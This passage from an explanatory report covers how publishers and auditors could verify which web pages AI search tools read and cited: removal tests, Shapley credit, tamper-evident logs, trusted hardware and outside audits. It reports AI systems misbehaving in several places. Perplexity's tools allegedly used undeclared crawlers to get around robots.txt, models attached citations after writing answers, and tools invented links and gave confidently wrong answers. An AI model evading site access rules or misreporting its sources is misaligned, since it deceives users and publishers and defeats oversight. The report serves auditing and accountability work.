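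Comparing scores is still a reasonable way to choose cases for closer study. If a tool repeatedly leaves one publisher's pages uncited while crediting lower-ranked pages from its own commercial partners, an auditor has good reason to investigate. Showing that a page shaped an answer requires an experiment on the answer. The auditor also has to trust the scores, because outsiders cannot recompute them without the provider's ranking model. A provider could lower the scores of uncited pages before releasing the log.

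### Who would adopt the standard

Strauss and colleagues think the technical work is largely done and adoption is the harder problem. Their case for adoption starts with business customers. Companies in law, medicine and finance increasingly want proof of where an answer came from, so providers that disclose more could charge them higher prices. Large customers could also refuse to buy from providers without standard logs, much as many now ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant's examination of a company's controls over matters such as data security.

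These customers may not want the same records as publishers, though. A law firm needs to know which sources support the answer it relies on, and has less reason to care whether the tool also read nine other pages without citing them. The SOC 2 comparison is also weak because an outside accountant prepares that report, whereas a provider would write its own retrieval log. A customer that required the log format but no outside check might receive a log with the uncited pages removed.

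Strauss and colleagues also think a smaller provider such as Perplexity could adopt the standard to win trust. So far, neither Perplexity nor OpenAI documents a hash or a relevance score for the web pages in its source lists, although OpenAI has lengthened its list since the audit.

The authors expect the most resistance from Google, because it controls both the dominant search index and a leading family of models. Full logs would strengthen publishers' case for higher fees and give regulators figures to use when setting rules for those payments. Google's move to an API that lists only cited pages is consistent with the expected resistance, though it doesn't establish the company's motive. The authors also accept that providers may hesitate to disclose more without some protection from liability, since a detailed log could become evidence against them.

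For these reasons they doubt that voluntary adoption would produce a universal standard, and want regulators to require search logs under laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's proposed disclosure rules. If the rule required only a hash and a score for each listed page, Google could comply by adding them to the cited pages it already returns, and the measured gap would still be zero. To be useful to publishers, the rule would have to require a list of every page whose text reached the model's context.

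## Testing whether a page that was read shaped the answer

Even a log that lists every page in the model's context may not show where a claim came from. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, in a question dated 8 August 2026. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website. The log and the link would look the same whether the model got the old name from the article's extract in the search results or remembered it from training and linked a page that agreed.

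A page supports a claim if its text backs the claim, and it influenced the claim if the answer would have been different without the page. Anyone with the page and the answer can check support by reading them. To check influence, an auditor also needs an answer written without the page, which the tool never produced. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call support "corroborative attribution" and influence "contributive attribution" in *ContextCite*. Wallat and colleagues require both before they call a citation faithful.

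A page can influence a claim without supporting it, as when a page gives minus 25 degrees as the limit for a heat pump and the model misreads it as minus 15. The reverse happens when a model ignores a page it has been given. Walters and colleagues put a Wikipedia page with the current facts into the prompts of three open models and asked them to check outdated claims about sport. Two of the models accepted one outdated claim in 100 between them, but the third, Qwen3-8B, accepted 8 of 49.

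In a related test, where the prompt also named a footballer's old club, the researchers tracked how strongly each layer of Qwen3-8B favoured the old and new clubs. When the model answered wrongly, it favoured the new club in part of the upper layers, then the old club in the final layers. The page had affected the model's internal calculation without changing its answer.

### The removal test

The direct way to test influence is to take one page out of the context and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying these along the answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For an answer A, a question q and a context C:

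influence of page i = log P(A | q, C) − log P(A | q, C without page i)

With natural logarithms, a score of 0 means removing the page made no difference, and a score of 0.69 means the page doubled the probability of the answer. A negative score means the page made the answer less likely. An auditor can also score a single sentence by treating the text before it as given.

The test fails when two pages contain the same fact. Suppose the model answers that a heat pump can keep a house warm at minus 20 degrees. Pages 1 and 2 report the same field test, and page 3 lists boiler prices.

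| Pages in the context | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.90 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 only | 0.10 |

Removing any single page changes nothing, so all three score zero. Removing both reports lowers the log-probability by 2.2, which shows that the answer depended on the field test. A publisher who saw only the individual scores would wrongly conclude that its report was as irrelevant as the page of boiler prices.

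### Sharing the credit between duplicates

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it, avoids this problem. It adds the pages to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each page contributes when it arrives:

Shapley value of page i = average over all orders of [v(earlier pages and i) − v(earlier pages)]

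Here v is the share of the full effect that a set of pages produces. In the example, v is 1 if the set includes page 1 or page 2, and 0 otherwise. Three pages have six possible orders. Page 1 comes before page 2 in three of them and contributes the whole effect each time, so its value is 3/6, or 1/2. Page 2 also gets 1/2, and page 3 gets 0. In log-probability, pages 1 and 2 each get 1.1 of the 2.2.

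*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) proposes using Shapley values to pay publishers. The scores add up to the total effect, so they can be used to divide a fixed payment, and pages that contribute equally get equal shares. But the equal split doesn't show that the model used both reports. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when two passages state the same fact, hiding either or both can't reveal which one the model read. The rule could also reward copying. If a third site republished the field test and the tool retrieved that copy too, each report would get a third, and a company that owned two of them would collect two thirds.

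Exact Shapley values also take many runs to compute, because the auditor has to run the model on every possible subset of the pages. For m pages that means 2^m runs, which is 64 for the six pages in the heat-pump context used earlier, about a million for 20 pages and about a trillion for 40. Removing one page at a time takes only m + 1 runs. Auditors can estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses about ten runs per page as a rule of thumb. That cuts the runs from about a million to about 200 for 20 pages, but only from 64 to about 60 for six.

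### Cheaper estimates

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate influence from a small number of random removals. Their method repeatedly drops a random selection of sentences from the context and records the probability of the original answer each time. It then fits a linear formula that predicts this probability, on a transformed scale, from which sentences are present, and each sentence's weight is its influence score. The fit pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

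The researchers tested the method on two small open models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three tasks: answering questions about a Wikipedia article, answering questions that needed several documents, and summarizing news. With 32 runs, its scores generally matched or beat those from attention weights, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context, the method ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. That was a fairly easy case, though, because a hidden instruction is usually the only possible cause of the strange answer it produces.

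Patel and colleagues estimate each page's contribution without rerunning the answer. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each page supports each point. If page 1 scores 0.9 on a point and page 2 scores 0.6, the pages share the first 0.6 equally and page 1 gets the remaining 0.3, so their final values are 0.6 and 0.3. On one set of questions with six sources each, this method used 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values needed, and its choice of sources agreed closely with human labels.

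However, the method divides credit among pages for supporting the answer, so a page the model ignored can still receive some. Human labels can't reveal this weakness because they also mark relevance. Still, the researchers had a good reason to avoid reruns. When a language model graded the rewritten answers, it gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two that meant the same thing to a human reader. With reruns, such differences in grading would have looked like a page's influence.

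### Copies and memories that hide influence

The duplicate problem is common in real documents. Yuan and colleagues studied questions about long reports with charts and tables, and found that in 19.5% of one test set, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the passage marked as the source. When they hid the marked passage and asked again, four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, still correctly answered 76% to 94% of the questions they had gotten right before. When the researchers hid every copy they had marked, the models correctly answered only 20% to 53%.

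Testing one passage therefore missed the dependence on the fact in 41% to 56% of correct answers. These figures come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, and the researchers made sure each context contained a copy. The problem may well be more common in web searches, since many news sites publish the same agency reports.

An auditor can reduce the error by finding the copies and removing them together. In three of the models, an automatic version of this closed 78% of the gap between hiding one passage and hiding all the marked copies. An auditor could use the near-duplicate fingerprints described earlier to find republished articles with little computation, but this would not match a chart to a sentence on another page that gives the same figures.

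The model's memory causes a similar problem, but an auditor can't fix it by removing more pages. If the model learned a fact in training, it can give the same answer without the page, so the page's score falls towards zero. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) by training three open models on cybersecurity texts. Each question came with three passages from those texts and three from texts the models had not been trained on. They compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages before and after training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56. They also adapted the methods to guess whether each passage came from the training texts, and the guesses were close to chance.

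Trinh and colleagues consider the low scores unfaithful because the page still contains the knowledge needed for the answer. But a low score can be correct under the definition of influence used here, since the tool would have given the same answer without the page. The choice of definition matters for payment. A newspaper whose archive was in the training data could score lower than a little-known site with the same facts, because the model had already learned from the newspaper.

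### Citations attached after the fact

Wallat and colleagues tested citations by adding words to a page rather than removing the page. They used Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents and cite them. After it answered, they copied a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens, to the end of another page and ran the question again. If the model now cited the altered page for that phrase, they took this as a sign that it was matching words to find a citation for an answer it already had.

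The 57% rate mentioned earlier was for altered pages that were relevant but previously uncited. The rate was 55% for pages the answer had already cited for something else and 12% for random pages. These rates count only the reruns in which the phrase appeared again.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control in which they planted nothing. When they planted words in pages that the answer already cited, 11% to 20% of new answers cited those pages for the planted claim. A larger share, 79% to 90%, cited the pages somewhere, but that doesn't show that the planting had an effect, because every answer had also cited them before the planting.

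In the researchers' clearest example, the model was asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon page. They acknowledge that a model told to answer from the supplied passages could be following its instructions when it cites a page containing those words. They did not check by hand how often this explained the result.

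Training a model to search well doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search models whose training rewarded correct answers, and none did better than the model they were built from. One did slightly worse on ordinary web text. All the models worked from fixed pages, so the result might differ when they run their own searches.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on another small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal signals to find which ones controlled whether it added a citation. They found that the decision relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appeared in the answer and the source.

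Some tools are designed to add citations after writing the answer. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system that finishes its answer and then uses a separate module to select the documents that support it. This reduced the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without affecting answer quality. The shorter list is useful to readers, but it records only which documents support the answer. The three or so left out may still have shaped the wording or the choice of facts, and an auditor would need to run removal tests on all five to find out.

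### Why one metric is not enough

Support is easier to test than influence, but automatic checks of it are also unreliable. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) audited eight metrics that researchers use to judge whether a source supports a sentence. Some metrics compare words or meanings, while others are models trained to judge whether one text implies another. The main comparison used 1,610 human judgements from four datasets, and a fifth dataset, HAGRID, served as a separate check.

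The table gives results for three of the metrics. Each number is the chance that the metric ranks a randomly chosen supported sentence above an unsupported one, so 0.50 is no better than a coin toss.

| Dataset | General entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
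| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The entailment model was the best metric for both AttributedQA and HAGRID but almost useless for LFQA, so long answers alone don't explain the failure. An auditor can't safely pick the metric with the best average on earlier datasets. When Ding and colleagues did this for each of the four main datasets in turn, the chosen metric fell short of the best one by 0.172 on average. Always using MiniCheck, a model built to check facts against documents, reduced the average shortfall to 0.044, but even MiniCheck was barely better than chance on ExpertQA.

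Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model used as a judge, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets. It cost about 100 times as much as the other metrics and gave no usable score for 15% of the items. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other far more than either agreed with people, so checking one such model against another is no substitute for human labels.

Before using any of these metrics on a commercial search tool, an auditor should have people label a sample of that tool's answers and then report how often the metric matches their labels. None of the eight metrics measures influence, however often it matches the labels.

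### Records an auditor would need

To rerun an answer, an auditor needs the exact text the model received. Downloading the original pages may not be enough, because a tool may shorten or rewrite a page before passing it to the model. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a system that summarised retrieved text in this way. Citation precision was 0.86 when Mody checked the claims against the summaries, but 0.12 against passages from the original sources. Mody used an automatic entailment model for these checks, without human calibration, so the true gap may be quite different.

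The auditor also needs the order of the passages, the model's version and settings, and any hidden instructions. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how the presentation of documents affects citations, is a good example of record-keeping. Each run has a file of prompt hashes, so other researchers can confirm that they have the same instructions. The provider would also have to keep the old model available. Before Patel and colleagues expanded their dataset, Anthropic retired one of the models they were using. A publisher disputing an answer two years later could also find that the model is no longer available, even if every record has been kept.

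Reruns also need a fixed set of search results. If the model searches again, the auditor can't tell whether the missing page or the new results changed the answer. Walters and colleagues solved this by saving ten search results for each fact and giving every model the same ten. But using saved results can change a model's behaviour. GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches with OpenAI's own search tool, compared with 9.9% in the saved version. Fixed results also hide a page's influence on later searches, such as when it leads the model to a better source.

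Finally, the auditor needs either the model's probabilities or enough reruns to estimate them, because the answer can vary even when the input doesn't. GPT-6.1 Sol changed between right and wrong on 3% of the comparison questions that Yuan and colleagues repeated unchanged. Suppose a claim appears in 90% of answers with a page and 70% without it. With 20 runs of each, the standard error of that 20-point difference is about 12 points, which is too large to rule out chance. With 100 runs of each, it is about 5.5 points. With the probabilities, the auditor could instead score the original answer once with the page and once without it.

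### Could the provider run the tests?

Some of these records would be difficult to hand over.

| Record or access | Likely conflict |
|---|---|
| Exact page text | Other publishers' copyright, and contracts with search suppliers |
| Order of the passages | Could reveal how the tool ranks pages |
| Model version and settings | Little for the name, more for unpublished settings |
| Hidden instructions | Trade secrecy |
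| Probabilities or unlimited reruns | Could help a competitor copy the model |

Copyright conflicts with only some disclosures of page text. A publisher can receive the text of its own page without infringing anyone else's rights, and exceptions for research or court proceedings may cover some other disclosures, depending on the country. But a removal test also needs the rest of the context, which usually belongs to other publishers. Encrypted page text of the kind Anthropic returns doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can't edit it to plant a phrase.

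The provider could instead run the tests on its own systems under supervision. The auditor would choose the answers and pages, and the provider would rerun each answer with and without the chosen page and return only the change in the answer's probability. The auditor would not need to see the other publishers' text, the hidden instructions or the ranking method. For the six-page heat-pump context, removing each page in turn would take seven runs if the provider used probabilities, or 700 if it estimated the effect from 100 answers per context.

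The auditor would still need ways to catch a faulty or dishonest test. The provider should first rerun the answer with nothing removed. If the original claims rarely appear, the rerun probably used the wrong model or context. The auditor could also add a page containing an invented fact, which the model can't know from training, and ask a question that depends on it. Removing that page should make the correct answer disappear, so if the provider reports no change, the test isn't working.

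The auditor should choose the pages only after the provider can no longer change the saved context, so that the provider can't prepare a version that gives the scores it wants. An independent expert with access to the provider's systems could confirm that the runs used the same model and settings as the original answer. Even then, the test can't cover a page that the provider left out of the saved context.

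## Making retrieval logs hard to alter

Before running removal tests on a saved context, an auditor needs to know that the provider hasn't edited it since the model wrote the answer. The provider can't vouch for this because it is the party being audited. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar objection to CloudTrail, Amazon's service for recording activity in its cloud. CloudTrail's fingerprints help customers detect changes to their logs, but customers have to trust Amazon to run the service honestly, so the fingerprints don't help in a dispute with Amazon.

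Website owners faced the same problem with the companies that vouch for their sites' identity. They have had a working answer since 2013.

### Certificate Transparency

When a browser connects securely to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate, a signed file confirming that the server belongs to the bank's web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, so a failure at one can endanger any website.

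In July 2011 an attacker broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued certificates for websites the attacker didn't control. In August someone used one for google.com to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Google's Ben Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar had known of the break-in for over a month. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar didn't have records of them all.

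Certificate Transparency, the response to such attacks, is a set of public logs that operators can add to but not rewrite. Google opened the first in March 2013 and filled it with certificates its crawler had found. According to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*, requiring logging from every website at once would have broken many of them, so browsers introduced the requirement in stages. Since 2018, Chrome has shown a full-page warning for sites whose certificates were issued after 30 April 2018 and don't comply with the logging policy.

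MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ* describes two kinds of checker. An auditor, built into the browser, requests proof that a certificate is in the log and that the log has only grown since the last check. A monitor searches the logs for certificates issued for particular names. MIT, for example, could watch for every certificate under mit.edu.

In 2017 the certificate logs showed that Symantec had improperly issued thousands of certificates and that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had backdated some of its own. Browser makers stopped trusting both companies.

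But a public log helps only if someone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Youfu Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) drew public attention to them on 3 September 2025, when three were still valid. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), published the next day, says the company had learned of them only in the past few days. Cloudflare had offered its customers a certificate monitoring service since 2019.

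Publishers would have a strong motive to watch a retrieval log, but missing entries would be harder to detect than in Certificate Transparency. There, a browser can reject a certificate that isn't in a log, because the server has to show it the certificate. A page that a model reads stays inside the provider's systems, so no browser or reader can notice if the log omits it.

### A Merkle tree with eight records

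The logs rely on a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. Suppose a provider writes one record per answer, containing the question, the page addresses and the passages in the context. It has eight records, R1 to R8, and R3 is for the heat-pump answer. The provider first hashes each record with a hash function H:

h1 = H(R1), h2 = H(R2), and so on to h8 = H(R8)

It then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

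h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8)

h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

The provider signs and publishes the root. The root is typically 32 bytes long, but it depends on every character of all eight records.

To prove later that R3 is in the log, the provider gives the auditor R3 and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes R3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get the root. If the result matches the published root, R3 has not changed since the provider published that root. If someone has deleted an address from R3 since then, h3 changes, and so does every hash calculated from it, including the root.

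Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, a proof for a log of a billion records needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. A tool that answered a billion questions a day would need 39 hashes after a year. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such logs for the actions of AI agents, cites an earlier design that needed 3 KB of proof for 80 million events.

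The auditor can also check that the log has only grown. When it held four records, its root was h1234. Once it holds eight, the provider sends h5678, and the auditor combines it with the saved h1234. If the result matches the new root, the first four records haven't changed.

A provider could still keep two versions of the log, each with valid proofs, and show one to publishers and the other to regulators. In 2016, the Spanish company Izenpe accidentally created two versions of a certificate log after using the log's signing key for testing, and was disqualified as a log operator. Auditors can catch this by comparing the signed roots they have received, since two conflicting roots for the same moment prove a fault. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes recording such values on a blockchain, where everyone can see the same ones.

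### What a published root does not prove

A published root can show that a log hasn't been altered since the root was published, but not that its records were complete or true. If R3 lists only four of the six pages in the heat-pump context, it will still pass the auditor's check. The provider can also edit R3 freely until it publishes the root, which gives it up to an hour if roots are hourly.

Users can catch some omissions, because anyone who received an answer knows that a record should exist and can ask for proof that it is in the log. But that proof doesn't show whether the record lists every page the model read.

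If the provider sorts the addresses before hashing them, it can also prove that a page is absent from the log by showing the two neighbouring entries between which the page's address would fall. The publisher then knows that its page isn't listed, but the model may have read it anyway.

Locking the records early still helps, because the provider has to decide what to leave out before it knows which answers someone will dispute. If a publisher later finds outside evidence that the tool read its page, the provider can't add the page to the old record unnoticed.

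### Signed answers and notarised connections

Auditors also need to show that their own evidence is genuine. A researcher who saves a source list from OpenAI's API can't easily prove that nobody edited the file. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that providers sign a hash of each request together with a hash of the response. Anyone with the provider's public key could then detect a change to either. When an answer arrives in pieces, the hash of each piece feeds into the next hash, so missing or reordered pieces are detectable.

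In Guan's design, when a trusted company changes an answer on its way to the user, it adds a signed receipt. In cases like Pickaxe, where users saw Perplexity's reference numbers without the sources, a publisher could use the receipt to see that the answer had changed after leaving Perplexity. Guan's prototype, which used a simulated provider on one computer, checked a simple response in about half a millisecond.

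Guan states that the signature doesn't rule out hidden retrieval. A dishonest provider can sign an incomplete source list, although it can't later deny having sent the list.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a program can prove it processed a web page correctly even if its operator made the page up, so evidence that the page is real has to come from another source. One remedy is to have an independent notary help run the encrypted connection between the tool and the website. The notary signs a fingerprint of what passes through the connection without seeing the contents. A search tool that fetched the newspaper's heat-pump report this way could later prove which version the newspaper's server sent.

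Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, tested this method on calls to commercial language models. The first call typically took 15% to 80% longer than a direct one. By the 32nd message of a conversation, calls took about two to seven times as long, because each had to resend the growing conversation. They didn't test web search, and their own notaries accepted at most 64 KB in each direction per session, which is too little for many web pages. They also assume that the remote service is honest and accept that the operator can withhold results, so a provider could notarise its connection to one newspaper and fetch another's article without a notary.

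### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the computer's operating system can't read or change. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the system hashes the program loaded there and produces a signed statement of the hash, called an attestation, which traces back to the hardware's maker. An auditor elsewhere can confirm which program is running by comparing the hash with the expected one.

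A provider could use one such program both to pass text to the model and to write the log. If the program couldn't pass text without logging it, it couldn't give the model six pages and record only four. This comes closer than a signature does to proving that the log is complete, because the auditor relies on the program's code rather than the provider's account of what happened.

However, an attestation identifies a program without showing that it logs accurately. Someone has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash, then repeat this after every update. Providers may be unwilling to publish the code, but an independent reviewer could examine it in confidence. The model must also run inside the protected area, or accept text only from it. Otherwise the provider could give the model a seventh page after the program had written the log.

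The hardware adds little delay. Grigor and colleagues routed calls to language models through a protected program, which increased response time by about 1% to 20%. They estimate that a model takes up to 1.3 times as long to run inside such hardware as outside it. But the auditor has to trust the hardware's maker, and the researchers note that attackers have found ways to extract secret keys from these systems.

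### Zero-knowledge proofs of the search

A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical evidence that lets others check that a computation ran correctly without seeing its private data. To use one for search, the provider first publishes a commitment to its index, a short value that fixes the contents much as a Merkle root does. The provider can then prove that a stated search method returns exactly the listed results from that index, without revealing the index.

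*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider may be malicious. It might cut a search short to save money, favour certain results or use an outdated index. The system proves that vector searches, which match by meaning, were run correctly. Proving a comparison of the query with every page would take too much computation, so the system follows links between similar items towards the closest match. It limits the search to a fixed number of steps and does in advance the work that depends on the size of the index. As a result, increasing the index from 1 million to 100 million items raised the proving time only from 0.80 to 1.98 seconds.

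*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a malicious provider, but its system produces a proof only when someone challenges a result. This suits audits, since most answers will never be disputed. The system groups similar items into clusters and searches the nearest clusters, which is easier to prove but less accurate. On a collection of 1 million images, its more accurate setting ranked the true closest match first in only half of the searches. Avramov and colleagues exceeded 90% on the same collection.

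Three other systems offer similar guarantees. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) prove searches of clustered indexes, while *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses linked items, as Atlas does. The researchers used different hardware and accuracy settings, so the times in this table are only a rough guide.

| System | Collection | Time to prove one search | Time to check the proof |
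|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 100 million image vectors | 2.0 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Atlas | 1 million longer image vectors | 36.7 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| V3DB, more accurate setting | 1 million image vectors | 29.2 seconds | Milliseconds |
| VERIF | 8 million text vectors | 11.6 seconds | 0.6 to 1.5 seconds |
| VeriRAG | 37 GB of data | 96 seconds | 3 seconds |
| zkRAG, using one processor thread | 1 million vectors | 50 seconds | Not stated |

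None of the five papers reports a trial on open web search. Avramov and colleagues used image collections and standard sets of questions and documents. Qiu and colleagues tested search quality on a fixed collection of 8.8 million text passages. But a web index changes constantly, so the provider would have to keep publishing new commitments, and auditors would need to know which one applied to a given answer. Qiu and colleagues suggest a transparency log for this. Commercial tools also combine several ranking methods, and the proof would have to cover all of them.

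Proving more searches takes more time. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking averaged 11.8 queries per answer in the study described earlier. At two seconds each, proving them would take about 23 seconds on a server like the 96-core machine that Avramov and colleagues used. At 13.3 seconds each, the time for their most accurate text search, it would take more than two and a half minutes.

Even a proof that took little computation would leave the provider two ways to hide how it treated a page. It could remove a newspaper from the index before committing to the index, since Avramov and colleagues don't try to prove that the index was built properly. It could also run a second search without a proof and give those results to the model. Every proof would then be valid, but the log would omit pages the model had read.

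To rule out the second search, the provider would have to prove that the model wrote the answer only from the logged context. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, took a step towards this by proving a complete run of a coding assistant. The proof took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check. A search tool would also need notarised connections, because without them the provider could prove that the model had read a page that no website sent.

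### Privacy and deletion in a log that only grows

*VCT* (2026), which describes a system for verifying conversations with language models, rejects a shared public log like those used for certificates, partly because users' questions, unlike certificates, are private. Conversations can also branch, for instance when a user goes back and edits a question, so conflicting histories that would suggest misconduct in a certificate log are normal in a chat. *VCT* therefore builds a separate Merkle tree for each conversation.

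A provider can keep the records private and publish only the roots, but the proofs may still leak information. The proof for R3 includes h4, the hash of another user's record, and outsiders can test guesses against it just as they can with a hashed address. Guan warns of this risk for short, predictable requests. The provider can prevent it by adding a different random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing:

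h4 = H(salt4, R4)

To open one record for an auditor, the provider hands over that record and its salt. The other records stay protected.

Salts also help with deletion. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, and requires companies not to keep it longer than necessary. A provider can still delete records from an append-only log because the tree needs only their hashes. If the user behind R3 asks for deletion, the provider can erase R3 and its salt and keep h3, and the proofs for the other seven records will still work. Without the salt, nobody can test guesses against h3. However, h3 could still count as personal data if the provider stored it with an account number or anything else that linked it to the user.

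Deletion also destroys evidence. A provider could erase an embarrassing record and claim that a user had requested the deletion. To make this harder, the log could include an entry for each deletion, with the date and reason, so that an auditor would notice a burst of deletions just after a publisher complained. Users who kept a copy of their record and its salt could still prove what it had contained.

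The provider could also hash the user's details separately from the page addresses, then delete the details early and keep the addresses for publishers. This works poorly when the addresses reveal the user's question, as with the pages about a rare cancer and a clinic. Salting each address separately would let a publisher open the entry for its own page without seeing the others. As with keyed hashes, though, the publisher would depend on the provider to find that entry.

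*Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (Tremblay Thibault, 2026) describes a way to search a committed collection without the server learning what the user asked. The user's device encrypts the query, and the user can still check that the search was correct. A private search of a collection the size of a clinical reference work takes one to three minutes of server time, and the largest collection tested had 2.68 million passages. The server would have no readable questions that need deleting, but auditors could not get the questions from it either.

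## Checking what was read without the provider's help

A tamper-evident log is most useful to a publisher who has separate evidence that a tool read a page, because the publisher can then check whether the log lists that page. Outsiders can collect some of this evidence themselves from the tool's answers and from their own websites.

### Audits of the answers alone

The easiest audits use only what any user can see. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the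 first three results of an ordinary Google search, so the articles weren't hard to find.

The tools generally gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Some tools invented links or cited republished copies. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee an accurate citation. The findings cover tools from early 2025, including Grok-2 and a test version of Grok-3, so they don't show how often current tools make the same mistakes.

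Later audits of answers have been larger, but they often have different starting points. In 2026, Seo and colleagues started with the links that tools gave and checked whether the linked pages supported the text. The Tow Center started with articles whose origin it already knew, so it could notice when a tool left out the right publisher altogether.

The Tow Center's method can't reveal pages that a tool read but did not cite. Suppose a tool reads a newspaper's article and a copy on a partner website, then links only to the copy. The auditor would see the same answer if the tool had never found the original. The test also asked for the source outright, which few users do. A tool that correctly names the newspaper when asked might still leave it out when answering a user's question about heat pumps.

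The researchers did find a hint of undisclosed reading. Several tools seemed to bypass robots.txt, the file in which a website states which crawlers may visit. But a tool that obeyed robots.txt could still recognise an article from a site that blocks it, if it had read a copy elsewhere or been trained on the text. To rule out both explanations, an auditor needs a page that is new and exists in only one place.

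### Cloudflare's closed websites

Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, built such pages in 2025 after customers complained that Perplexity could still access content they had closed to it. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes the test. Cloudflare bought several new domains that were not publicly discoverable and that no search engine had indexed. It barred all crawlers in robots.txt and added rules to block Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the domains, and the answers described their exact content in detail.

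If the setup was as Cloudflare describes, neither training nor a copy elsewhere can explain those answers. The pages' text must have reached the model and affected what it wrote, so the test, unlike an ordinary source list, is evidence of retrieval, consumption and influence together.

Establishing who fetched the pages is harder. Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to attribute visits from an undeclared crawler to Perplexity. It estimated that this crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawler. Readers can't check the attribution from Cloudflare's post. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) in its lawsuit against Perplexity, the company's help pages stated that it crawled only in compliance with robots.txt.

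Two comparisons make Cloudflare's account more convincing. When Cloudflare managed to block the undeclared crawler, Perplexity's answers about the content became less specific, much as one would expect from a removal test. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's crawler fetched robots.txt and stopped, and Cloudflare saw no further visits from other crawlers.

The test has weaknesses too. Cloudflare doesn't report how many domains it used or how many questions it asked, and it sells the blocking services that the post recommends. Its questions were about the test domains, so the test didn't measure how often the tool reads closed pages when answering ordinary questions. Cloudflare also expected the crawling to change as soon as it published the post, so the result may not describe Perplexity in December 2026.

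### Reddit's test post

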